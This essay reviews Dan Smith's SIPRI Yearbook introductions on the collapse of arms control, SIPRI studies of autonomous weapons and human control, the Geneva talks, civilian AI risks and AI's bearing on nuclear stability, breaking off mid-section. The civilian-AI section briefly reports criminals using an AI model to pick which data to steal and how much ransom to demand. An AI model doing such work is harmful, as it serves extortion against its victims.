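# Dan Smith of SIPRI on AI, Emerging Technology and International Security

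## Dan Smith, SIPRI and the decline of arms control to 2024

Dan Smith (born 1951) is a British peace researcher who directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from 1 September 2015 until September 2025. Every year he wrote the opening chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, the institute's annual review of armaments, disarmament and international security. Over that decade most of the agreements that limited the great powers' weapons lapsed or broke down, and he described this in his chapters as it happened. In the 2025 chapter, his last, he warned that AI and other new technologies would make a new nuclear arms race more dangerous than the old one. The chapters up to 2024 contain much of the reasoning behind that warning, although he hardly mentions AI in them.

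Smith took a degree in English literature at Cambridge in 1973 and went to work for Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. In 1976 he turned to research on British defence policy. In 1980 he and the historian E. P. Thompson edited *Protest and Survive*, a collection of essays whose title parodied *Protect and Survive*, the government's booklet of advice for a nuclear attack. He directed the Peace Research Institute Oslo from 1993 to 2001 and led International Alert, a peacebuilding organisation in London, from 2003 to 2015. He also produced several editions of *The State of the World Atlas* and three crime novels.

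When SIPRI (2025) announced that the former Egyptian diplomat Karim Haggag would succeed Smith, its board chair credited Smith with widening the institute's research to include emerging technologies, development and environmental change. The Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar, lists Smith's own interests as mediation, ecological security, the crisis in world order and regional security in the Middle East and Northeast Asia.

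SIPRI dates from 1966. Its *Annual Review 2017* describes the institute as independent and working from open sources. Newspapers quote its figures on military spending, arms transfers and nuclear warheads more than any other part of its work. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Yearbook's 50th edition, Smith (2019) recalled that SIPRI's first director, Robert Neild, wanted a "factual and balanced account" of the arms race and of attempts to stop it. Smith named two constants in the institute's character, a commitment to facts and a commitment to peace. The two commitments can conflict. Most of the Yearbook consists of data and specialist chapters, while the introduction is the director's own essay. Smith admitted in the 2020 edition that any overall verdict on the state of the world is partly subjective.

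He used three terms throughout his writing on weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons, usually with a way to check compliance. It may leave both sides heavily armed. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons.

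### Three treaties and how they ended

The oldest of the three treaties that matter most here shows most clearly how those terms are connected. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one could destroy 900 of the other's in a surprise attack. The remaining 100 would still deter it, because they are enough to destroy 100 cities. But if the attacker also had a missile shield that could stop most of those 100, retaliation would no longer look certain. The country without a shield would then have reason to build more missiles or, in a crisis, to fire before it lost them. A defensive weapon can therefore weaken deterrence, and this effect grows as arsenals shrink.

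The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 dealt with this by limiting missile defences. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles, and after a 1974 amendment it allowed each of them a single site with no more than 100 interceptors. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002. Smith noted in his 2018 *Introduction* that Russia's reaction at the time was muted, perhaps because the two countries agreed a new treaty on strategic warheads the same year. Russia began to complain loudly around 2007, after the United States announced plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe.

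Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers. The United States came to believe that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile in 2008. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left in August 2019. Russia then suspended its own obligations, and the United States promptly tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had prohibited.

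New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its predecessor, the 1991 START I treaty, had allowed 6,000 warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles. These cuts and others reduced the world total from 65,000–70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 14,470 at the end of 2017, by Smith's figures. New START came close to lapsing in 2021. At the end of 2018 there were no talks on renewing it, and Trump had called it one-sided. His national security adviser, John Bolton, who had equated it with unilateral disarmament in 2010, said there was plenty of time. Washington and Moscow extended it for five years in February 2021, but Russia suspended its participation two years later.

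Russia and the United States also pulled back from other agreements. In 2023 Russia formally withdrew from the 1990 treaty that capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons in Europe, which it had stopped applying long before. The same year it revoked its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, but promised to keep observing the moratorium on testing and running the monitoring stations on its soil. The United States had left the 2015 agreement restricting Iran's nuclear programme in 2018, while international inspectors were still finding Iran in full compliance. Smith said bluntly that the decision was a political measure aimed at Iran and that the evidence supported no technical objection.

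### The introductions of 2016 to 2019

Smith's early introductions report both setbacks and progress. In the 2016 edition he called 2015 one of the darkest years for international stability since the end of the cold war, but in his 2017 *Introduction* he recalled that it was also a year of working institutions, with new agreements on climate and development. By 2018, however, he wrote that global security had deteriorated markedly over ten years, and he discussed nuclear weapons first.

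Much of that chapter concerns the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states without nuclear weapons voted to adopt in July 2017. Smith treated it as a dispute about deterrence. The treaty's opponents, including all the main nuclear powers except China, whose position was more ambiguous, hold that nuclear weapons keep them and the world safer. Its supporters hold that as long as the weapons exist, somebody may use them, on purpose or by accident, and that no probability of this is low enough to accept. Despite his past as a campaigner, Smith did not take a side. He predicted that political weight would settle the question and saw a weakness on each side. The supporters were losing momentum, with only six more states signing in the rest of 2017 after the first fifty, and the nuclear powers and their allies would always be a minority in every international forum except the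 UN Security Council.

His account of the INF dispute, written as the treaty was collapsing, is the most detailed piece of arms control analysis in these chapters. Russia denied the American charge that it had violated the treaty and made three of its own: that the United States used forbidden missiles as targets in tests, that some of its armed drones were in effect cruise missiles, and that the launchers of Aegis Ashore, its missile defence system in Europe, could also fire offensive missiles. Russia also complained about procedure, because the treaty's commission for settling such disputes did not meet between 2003 and 2016, the years in which the American suspicions arose. Smith reported this complaint but weakened it considerably by noting that the commission met in 2016 and 2017 and made no progress. He also traced how the NATO allies' wording changed. In July 2018 they called a Russian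 violation the "most plausible assessment"; by December they supported the finding outright, in part because French and Dutch intelligence claimed to have confirmed it.

Smith did not treat the missile as the full explanation. NATO said that its missile defences in Europe were directed at Iran, but Moscow never believed this and said repeatedly that they would erode its ability to retaliate. Smith conceded that nobody could prove a link between the American defences and the Russian missile, but he found one plausible on its face because the Russian statements were so persistent. The timing only partly supports him. A missile that flew in 2008 must have been in design before the 2007 announcement about Eastern Europe, so if American policy prompted it, the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 is the more likely cause. Russia may also have been responding to China, which was not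 bound by the INF Treaty and was building missiles of exactly this range within reach of Russia.

The same chapter also discusses outer space. In June 2018 Trump announced a Space Force, a sixth branch of the US military, which would draw its personnel from the existing services and have a new agency to speed up equipment purchases. Smith focused on the lack of rules. He counted no agreement on military activity in space since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, though he passed over the Moon Agreement of 1979, which few states have joined. Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space in 2008, and with China a revised version in 2014. The United States objected that nobody could verify it and that it left out weapons fired at satellites from the ground. This is a serious objection, since such weapons already existed. Smith thought the Space Force might at least add some urgency to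 the talks, but he expected no real progress until relations between the powers improved.

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy, widened the circumstances in which the United States might use nuclear weapons to include some non-nuclear threats, such as cyber threats, and proposed new low-yield warheads. The Nuclear Posture Review argued that this would deter more kinds of attack, but critics replied that it would lower the threshold for nuclear war. American officials justified the warheads partly by a supposed Russian doctrine of "escalate to de-escalate", meaning the early use of a nuclear weapon to end a war on good terms. Smith found no clear evidence that the idea had ever entered official Russian thinking, and he judged that the two countries had about the same threshold for nuclear use. That judgement is generous to Washington, because the Russian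 text of 2010 referred to a threat to the very existence of the state, while the American one referred to vital interests, including those of allies, which covers much more.

### New technology enters in 2020

The 2018 introduction does not mention AI, cyber operations, space or autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action). The 2019 introduction mentions space and cyber operations. Machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, appears in one sentence of the 2020 *Introduction*, where Smith (2020) wrote that the challenge of cyber, machine learning and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) had not yet fully entered discussions of arms control, even though all three were already part of weapons development.

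Smith doubted that a new arms race would repeat the one of the 1960s and 1970s, when Washington and Moscow each tried to match or beat the other's numbers of bombers, missiles and warheads. He saw instead an asymmetric competition, in which each side answers the other's measures with a different kind of countermeasure. If one side builds interceptors, for instance, the other has a reason to build glide vehicles that can manoeuvre around them. He listed hypersonic gliders, missile defence, systems in outer space and the contest for cyber supremacy among the likely fields. Non-nuclear systems were also increasingly shaping the nuclear balance.

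This makes arms control difficult, and Smith concluded that future agreements might not rest on equal reductions and might cover more than nuclear weapons. The old treaties set equal limits on the same kinds of weapons, such as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for each side. Nobody has a comparable way to weigh a cyber capability against a missile. Smith didn't offer one, and he declined to forecast whether the result would be more or less stable than the cold war. He returned to the same competition in his 2025 introduction, with AI at its centre.

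He also had a current example of cyber operations in a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump reportedly approved air strikes in response, then called them off minutes before they were due, and the United States launched a cyberattack on Iran's missile control systems instead. Smith took this as a sign that the next regional war would bring attacks on critical infrastructure, and that cyberspace needed "rules of the road", though one could also see it as good news that a cyberattack had replaced bombing.

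That year the United States also wanted China to join any new nuclear talks. Smith understood the political appeal of this but saw logic in China's refusal, since Russia and the United States held over 90 per cent of the world's warheads and China about 2 per cent, fewer than France. China's arsenal soon outgrew France's. Smith also asked whether India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and Britain should take part, and the question of whom to include has only become harder since.

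### From technical limits to restraint

After a pause, the tone darkened. Smith (2021), in *Introduction*, looked back on five years of more armed conflicts, higher military spending and a crisis in nuclear arms control. Smith (2022), in *Introduction*, described 2021 after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Smith (2023), in *Introduction*, reported open armed conflict in 56 countries, up from fewer than 30 in 2010, and military spending of $2.2 trillion. His statements to the press were starker than the chapters. When the 2022 Yearbook was released, the trade magazine Asia Pacific Defence Reporter carried his remark that the risk of somebody using nuclear weapons seemed higher than at any time since the height of the cold war.

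Smith (2024), in *Introduction*, made the argument to which the earlier chapters had been leading. Much of the arms control enterprise, which began with the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, now seemed to him at risk of ending. He wrote that the props of its architecture had been "actively kicked away", which he thought more accurate than saying it had crumbled. The world was losing "agreed restraint on states' behaviour", he argued, as well as technical limits on types and numbers of weapons. He attributed most of the damage in 2023 to Russia, but called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 "the fateful first step".

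The distinction matters because two governments that still want a ceiling of 1,550 warheads can negotiate another if it lapses, or simply keep to the old one, but a new treaty will not restore restraint itself if that has gone. Four years earlier, Smith had given the best example of restraint outlasting a failed treaty. The United States never ratified SALT II, the strategic arms treaty of 1979, and relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, yet both sides informally agreed to respect its limits. Smith thought this helped prepare the way for the real reductions that followed from the mid-1980s.

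Smith's evidence that it has gone is weaker than the idea itself. He pointed to American arms transfers to Taiwan from existing stocks, which modified fifty years of deliberate ambiguity; near-collisions between Chinese and American ships and aircraft; and the American and British strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen in January 2024, which the UN Security Council had not authorized. Some of this is certainly reckless, but none of it broke an arms control agreement. Great powers also did comparable things in the heyday of arms control, when the United States was bombing North Vietnam and Soviet and American warships were harassing each other at sea. Smith discussed the lost treaties and the rougher conduct together without showing that one led to the other.

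The claim about 2002 calls for similar caution. The sequence is defensible, although the US Senate had already voted down the test ban treaty in 1999. The causal claim is hard to reconcile with what Smith wrote in 2018. He reported then that Russia reacted quietly to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, that it later came to see many arms control agreements as products of its own former weakness, and that the annexation of Crimea in 2014 was among the decisive moments in the breakdown of relations. New START itself came eight years after the supposed first step. If Russia was intent on recovering its position, it might well have left some of these treaties anyway. Smith's claim is stronger on how the withdrawal made later agreements more difficult. Once the United States was free to build missile defences without limit, it was harder to persuade Russia to accept each later ceiling on missiles.

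Smith also answered longtime critics of arms control. Some found it too slow, too limited and too obliging to the military and arms makers, a view common in the peace movement where he began. Others thought it was one-sided, helped the adversary and obstructed promising weapons. Others again said it protected the privileges of states that already had nuclear weapons. Smith did not refute these complaints, but replied that "even so", for a time, international politics rested on an assumption that the great powers understood the dangers of unrestrained military rivalry and chose to limit it. The principle then spread, so that almost every state gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and chemical weapons under the convention of the 1990s.

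This defence concedes a lot, probably rightly. The record on numbers is hard to dismiss, since roughly four in five of the world's warheads are gone. The harder objection, which Smith did not list, is that arms control reflects good relations but does little to create them. His own chapters support this objection. The great reductions came as the cold war was ending, and in 2018 he observed that arms control had stalled whenever Soviet–American relations soured. The main evidence against it is a single case, SALT II, in which two hostile governments kept to limits because the limits suited them both.

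The rest of the 2024 chapter covers the war in Gaza and Western double standards, the failure of sanctions to change Russian policy, and above all the climate. In the closing pages, Smith argued against the realist theorist Hans Morgenthau, who saw international politics as a struggle for power. Smith replied that defining national interest as power makes no sense if the natural environment stops supporting human life, and he recommended cooperation on specific problems, such as pandemics and shipping lanes, over grand schemes for a new order. The chapter does not mention AI, cyber operations, outer space or autonomous weapons, and comes closest with a passing reference to UN papers on "the digital future". This was in the spring of 2024, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT and four years after SIPRI had hosted a discussion of AI and strategic stability at the Munich Security Conference.

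## SIPRI's research on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2015–2025

By the time Smith wrote his single sentence on machine learning in the 2020 Yearbook, others at SIPRI had been working on military AI for years. In 2025, Stefan Löfven, the chair of SIPRI's board, credited Smith with widening the institute's research. The Yearbook's tables of contents support that credit, which might otherwise be read as routine praise for a departing director.

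The 2019 edition had no chapter on AI. In its summary, SIPRI (2019) covered autonomous weapons in one paragraph of a chapter on conventional arms control, alongside small arms and cybersecurity. SIPRI (2024) covered AI in a chapter with cyberspace and outer space, and SIPRI (2025) gave each of the three its own chapter. This growth was partly a response to events. In 2023 the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI, and governments met at new summits on military AI in The Hague and on AI safety at Bletchley Park. SIPRI also already had specialists in the field, and had published its first large study of autonomy in 2017. Of the seven researchers listed in SIPRI's overview *Emerging military and security technologies*, five belong to a programme on the governance of AI. The programme's director, Vincent Boulanin, helped write all three main studies of 2017 and 2020.

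The proposals in these studies belong to their authors, not to Smith. SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* states that its recommendations do not reflect the institute's own views.

Jan Oberg, who directs a peace research foundation in Sweden, accused SIPRI in *SIPRI's ongoing decay from peace to mainstream military security* (2025) of abandoning its statutes, which call for research on peaceful solutions to conflicts and on stable peace. He blamed money from NATO governments and a lack of "creative or moral leadership", and suggested renaming the institute the Stockholm International Military Security Institute. He did not name Smith, but he has made the charge since 2016, a period that covers nearly all of Smith's term.

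Oberg's complaint is weak as history. SIPRI's first director wanted a factual account of the arms race, so counting weapons was the institute's original job. The wider agenda that Löfven praised also included development and the environment, which are hardly military subjects. Oberg gives no example of a finding that a funder influenced. His complaint has more force against the general approach of the AI research. SIPRI's AI researchers mostly accept that armies will adopt AI and that some states will keep nuclear weapons, and they ask how to make this less dangerous. A peace researcher of Oberg's kind would start by questioning both assumptions.

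### What already exists

In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen examined what armies already had, whereas much of the early debate about "killer robots" concerned machines that nobody had built. They used open sources to compile a dataset of 381 weapon systems and unarmed military robots, and recorded what each could do without an operator in five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence gathering, working with other machines, and "health management" (monitoring its own faults and fuel). For example, a drone that lands itself but leaves every attack to its pilot is autonomous in mobility but not in targeting.

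Boulanin and Verbruggen found that weapons able to select and attack targets on their own had been in service for decades, and that most were defensive. At least 89 countries had air defence systems with an automatic mode, which crews use when missiles arrive too fast for a person to respond. Some tanks carry smaller systems that shoot down incoming rockets. People supervise these weapons and can switch them off. The only offensive type they found was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it detects a target. Israel's Harpy, for instance, homes in on radar signals. Its users decide beforehand where it will search, for how long, and for what.

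The target-recognition software was crude. It compared sensor readings with stored signatures, a technique from the 1970s, and performed much worse in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. It could identify a radar or a tank, but it could not tell whether a man with a rifle was a soldier, a farmer or somebody trying to surrender, a distinction the laws of war require attackers to make.

Boulanin and Verbruggen therefore advised diplomats to stop arguing about "full" autonomy and to ask how each function changes human control. They also wanted the talks to cover swarms and the processing of intelligence. Including intelligence processing now looks wise, because software that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not usually defined as an autonomous weapon, yet the officer may have little time or information with which to disagree. By 2026, participants in UN talks on military AI were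 discussing a complete ban on AI in targeting systems (Arms Control Association 2026).

The dataset itself went out of date faster. Open sources show what manufacturers advertise but not what armies hide, and a software update can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous without changing its appearance. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cited activists who said that armies had already used drones able to strike independently in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

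### What human control requires

In 2020 SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Boulanin, Neil Davison, Netta Goussac and Moa Peldán Carlsson began with the problem that a person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, where, or when. Unlike a soldier who fires a rifle, that person has chosen only a type of target. The longer the weapon operates and the more its surroundings change, the less its user can foresee.

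They proposed three kinds of control. Users can limit the weapon itself, by restricting what it may attack, for how long and over what area. They can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. And they can stay in contact with the weapon to supervise it and stop it if necessary. A ship's defensive gun is subject to all three if it is active for a few minutes against fast objects over open sea, supervised by an officer who can stop it. A loitering weapon that searches a city for vehicles all afternoon without a radio link may be subject to none. Human control is therefore a combination of limits and need not include approval of every shot. If one kind of limit is weak, the others need to be stronger.

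This helps with a problem that has troubled the diplomats from the start: they have no agreed legal definition of an autonomous weapon. If the term covers everything that can select and attack targets without further human action, it includes air defences that dozens of states already rely on. Human Rights Watch (2021) used a narrower description, weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control", which makes the whole category objectionable by definition and shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. A 2018 Chinese position paper was much narrower still, describing unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start and that can learn beyond what their makers expect. China can support a ban on such weapons without giving up much, since hardly any army would want them.

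The wording on human control is just as contested. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack. The draft under negotiation in Geneva in early 2026 referred to context-appropriate human judgement and control, a phrase that offered something to each side. At a meeting on that draft, according to the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, one delegation wanted to prohibit all systems that do not allow such control and all unpredictable systems. Others complained that the draft no longer included previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

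Most supporters of new rules now favour a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The ban would cover weapons that nobody can use without breaking the laws of war, such as those whose effects users cannot limit. The others would be subject to limits on targets, duration, area and scale. These limits closely resemble the controls in the SIPRI–ICRC study, but the ICRC was also pressing governments directly, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the study influenced anyone. A practical advantage of the approach is that it doesn't require agreement on which weapons, such as a ship's gun, count as "killer robots".

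It is difficult to decide which weapons a ban should cover. A ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully only repeats existing law. The ICRC has therefore asked since 2021 for a ban on all autonomous weapons designed to attack people, as well as on unpredictable ones. That would change what armies may build, and the military powers oppose it. Busby and Cuthbertson (2018), in *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting*, also named South Korea, Israel and Australia among the opponents of a ban. The United States has argued that the existing laws of war are enough and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. The argument about precision is fair for a missile aimed at a radar, but it does not address the ICRC's concern about a weapon whose user cannot foresee whom it will kill.

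### The talks in Geneva and New York

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an early-1980s treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2018 a group of governmental experts discussed how to characterise autonomous weapons, what part humans should play, the likely military uses and the options for a response. The group did not agree on what to do next, but states extended its mandate into 2019. At the CCW's review conference in December 2021 a majority wanted to negotiate new rules, but the conference ended without a decision to start negotiations.

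The expert group made more progress in 2023, when it adopted language that SIPRI thought could serve as the basis for two-tier rules. The same year, the UN General Assembly opened its own discussion. The General Assembly votes by majority, so states could write a treaty outside the CCW without the opponents, as they did with landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of those treaties. Such a treaty on autonomous weapons might still make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the states most likely to build them.

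So far the General Assembly has mostly put pressure on the talks in Geneva. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, 161 states supported a resolution urging the experts to finish early. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026. In 2025 a further resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete their text "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots 2025). That September, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the draft. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the convention (Stop Killer Robots 2026). Those 66 are just over half the membership, but the convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

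Robert in den Bosch, the experts' Dutch chair, told a preparatory committee that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report contained a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced this as an agreement by 128 countries, while campaigners criticised leading countries for stalling. The consensus depended on the clause about the instrument's nature, because it let states accept the same paragraphs while some imagined a treaty and others a voluntary declaration.

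The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, had to deal with that question. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The talks ran past their deadline on Friday 20 November, with Russia among the states holding them up. On Saturday the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

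The result is better than that of 2021, because the parties now have a common text and a date, but it is still poor. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", and two more years of talks will also give armies time to buy weapons that they will then be reluctant to give up.

### Risks from civilian AI

Autonomous weapons dominated the diplomacy for so long that other dangers had no obvious forum. From 2022 to 2025 SIPRI and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs ran an EU-funded project on one of these dangers, the effect of civilian AI on peace and security. The project included seven dialogues with a mix of participants, six private roundtables with companies, and workshops and roundtables for students and professors. SIPRI's report on the project cites an incident from August 2025, so it appeared at the very end of Smith's term or after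 it.

The paper distinguishes misuse, accidents and structural risks, meaning the unintended effects of AI on society at large. It gives three examples of misuse. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording circulated in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Criminals used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. Armies have used drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI on a huge scale in Ukraine, although the company opposes this. The extortion case supports the paper's main argument best, because the model did work for which the criminals would otherwise have needed skilled people. The other two examples are weaker, since nobody knows whether the recording changed the Slovak result, and a cheap drone is useful to an army with or without AI.

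The paper's accident scenario is a chain of events: chatbots fill the internet with errors, people trust official information less, and then a large cyberattack paralyses part of a country. A government that wants to avoid blaming the wrong state may then find it harder to calm the public. This is plausible but speculative, and the paper acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely or severe such scenarios are.

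Their remedy is "responsible innovation", in which developers look early for harmful uses of their work and reduce them. The consultations gave them good reason to doubt that developers would do this voluntarily. Smaller companies commonly said that the risk of military or criminal use of their products was rarely a top priority, and large companies were uneven in what they disclosed. The authors concluded that self-governance would not be enough and that governments must set minimum standards and support independent testing.

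### AI and nuclear weapons

Smith later drew on *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), a study of AI and nuclear weapons by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues. They collected data on the AI plans of the nuclear-armed states and held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, then one in New York that brought the regions together. At the workshops, AI experts met specialists in arms control and nuclear strategy. Covering several regions was a sensible way to avoid a purely American and Russian view. Governments reveal little about their nuclear forces, however, so the evidence is better on what they hope to do with AI than on what they have installed.

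The authors saw possible uses for AI throughout a nuclear arsenal, both in missiles and submarines and in nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures and systems that detect attacks, advise leaders, and authorize and transmit orders. Some of these uses could make war less likely. Machine learning is good at finding patterns in large amounts of sensor data, so it could give leaders earlier and more reliable warning, and so more time to think. It could also help protect command networks from cyberattack and check compliance with arms control agreements.

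The same ability to find patterns could weaken deterrence. Suppose again that one country could destroy 900 of another's 1,000 warheads, and that the remaining 100 are safe because they are hidden on submarines and mobile launchers. An AI system that found them would threaten the second country's ability to retaliate as surely as a missile shield would. Even if the second country only believed that such a system might work, it would have a reason to build more warheads or to plan to launch them at the first warning. Boulanin and colleagues therefore worried about how states perceive each other's AI, including AI in conventional forces, as well as what it can do.

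They also feared that states would install unreliable systems to avoid falling behind. Machine learning can fail in ways its designers do not expect, and there are no real examples of a nuclear attack to train it on. In a crisis, a false alarm from such a system could lead to inadvertent nuclear war, meaning one that nobody set out to start.

They proposed modest measures: more awareness of the problem among officials, more openness between nuclear-armed states about how they use AI, cooperation on making it safe, and agreed limits, such as keeping the decision to launch in human hands. The last is the easiest to support in public. The Arms Control Association reported that many participants in the 2026 UN talks on military AI insisted that humans must make decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the meeting reached no consensus on binding or voluntary measures. A promise about the launch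 decision also doesn't cover the use of AI in early warning. A president with ten minutes to decide could keep that promise while relying on software's account of the attack.

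## The 2025 warning of a nuclear arms race shaped by AI

AI became part of Smith's own argument in his last introduction, *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge*, which SIPRI published in June 2025 (Smith, 2025). The sixteen-page chapter has one six-sentence paragraph on AI, after quantum technology and missile defence, in its account of a new nuclear arms race.

Smith began with the fall in the world's nuclear weapons. By his figures there were 12,240 of them as 2025 began, compared with about 64,000 four decades earlier. (His 2018 figure for the mid-1980s was slightly higher; estimates for those years vary.) But military stockpiles, meaning warheads deployed or in storage for use, had begun to grow. China and India together added an estimated 108 warheads in a year. SIPRI's *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), the press release for the Yearbook,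 put China's growth at about 100 a year, so nearly all of the added warheads were Chinese.

The increase was about 1 per cent of the world's stockpiles, and smaller than the number of old warheads that went out of service. The world total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling, so it can fall while the number of usable warheads grows. This happened again the following year. SIPRI (2026) counted 12,187 warheads in January 2026, 54 fewer than a year earlier, but 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, 131 more than a year earlier.

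Smith nevertheless expected a race in quality more than in numbers. It would take place mainly in cyberspace, outer space and the oceans, and it would be even harder to tell who was ahead. If two countries each deploy 1,550 warheads, and one learns to track the other's submarines or disable its early-warning satellites, their forces are no longer equal even though the warhead count has not changed. Smith therefore thought that the old, largely numerical formulas of arms control would "no longer suffice".

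The contrast between a numerical last race and a qualitative new one is overstated. Washington and Moscow also competed over accuracy, quieter submarines and missiles with several warheads, and they signed the ABM Treaty in response to a new technology. Numbers are also already a large part of the new race. SIPRI expected Russia and the United States to deploy more warheads once New START expired, and reported projections of up to 1,500 warheads for China by 2035. Quality and quantity also affect each other. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for SIPRI (2025), thought that China was building more warheads partly because it feared that advanced American conventional weapons could destroy the ones it had. Governments will therefore still need to count warheads, which Smith's wording allows for.

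He also wrote that the risks would probably be "more diverse and more serious" than in the last arms race. The claim that they would be more diverse is easy to defend, but he did not show that they would be more serious. The last race included the Cuban missile crisis and arsenals five times as large as today's.

### Submarines and missile shields

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of atoms and particles to compute, communicate or measure. Smith mentioned their effect on codes, but his main example was submarines. Planners assume that an enemy cannot find nuclear-armed submarines in the open ocean, and quantum sensors might make that assumption less reliable.

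One such sensor is a magnetometer, which measures the slight disturbance that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor needs eight times the sensitivity to double its range, and it must still distinguish the submarine from natural variations. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at sea and destroy them all at about the same time. This requirement protects a country less if it keeps only one submarine on patrol, as Britain usually does. Smith was suitably cautious and wrote only that the technology "could" have this effect.

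Machine learning may become a danger to submarines sooner than quantum technology. In a 2024 background paper for SIPRI, Chernavskikh reported that the US Navy had taken just one year to develop a system for detecting underwater threats, by adding commercial machine learning to drones it already had. The United States, Britain and Australia were studying how AI could speed up the analysis of sonar data to track Chinese submarines. France was doing similar work, and China had invested in an underwater drone for hunting submarines. Smith cited this paper but linked the danger to submarines only with quantum technology, leaving out some of the best evidence for his own case about AI.

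Chernavskikh and Palayer expected the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states, including submarines, to survive an attack in the near term, even if the attacker used AI. They thought smaller and less varied arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, were more vulnerable.

Smith wrote that President Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against Soviet missiles was a "pipe dream", but that many people now consider such a shield realistic. In the decade before 2025, American governments justified their missile defences mainly by the threat from states such as Iran and North Korea, and relied on retaliation to deter Russia and China. In January 2025 Trump ordered a shield against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", and his administration later named it Golden Dome. Smith objected that a shield that works lets its owner "wield the nuclear sword" without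 fear of retaliation, the same concern that was behind the ABM Treaty.

Nobody knows whether the missile shield would work, as Smith acknowledged. A shield that stopped nine out of ten warheads would still let through 155 of the 1,550 that New START allowed Russia. The arms race does not depend on whether the shield works, because Russian planners have to allow for the possibility that it does. Smith noted that the prospect of a shield was already encouraging investment in ways around it, and this step of his argument has the most evidence behind it. One such way is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself, since no missile shield could stop it.

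Smith next wrote that starting a nuclear war makes no rational sense in any credible circumstances, even if missile defences improve and submarines become easier to find. This fits badly with both examples. If he is right, it is hard to see what a missile shield would free its owner to do. The examples could still matter if leaders misjudge their chances, or fear that an enemy will. Chernavskikh and Palayer described a government that thinks an attack is imminent and decides that its best option is to strike the enemy's nuclear weapons first. Such a strike would be deliberate, even if the government was wrong about the attack. Smith was more interested in inadvertent war, and he discussed AI mainly as a possible cause of it.

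### Speed and the Petrov case

Smith argued that states will compete for an advantage in AI for both attack and defence, because it can handle huge amounts of data quickly. He accepted that AI has benefits, such as better monitoring of arms control agreements, but he warned that "careless adoption" could significantly increase nuclear risk. New technologies speed up decisions in a crisis, and a war could then result from miscommunication, misunderstanding or a technical accident.

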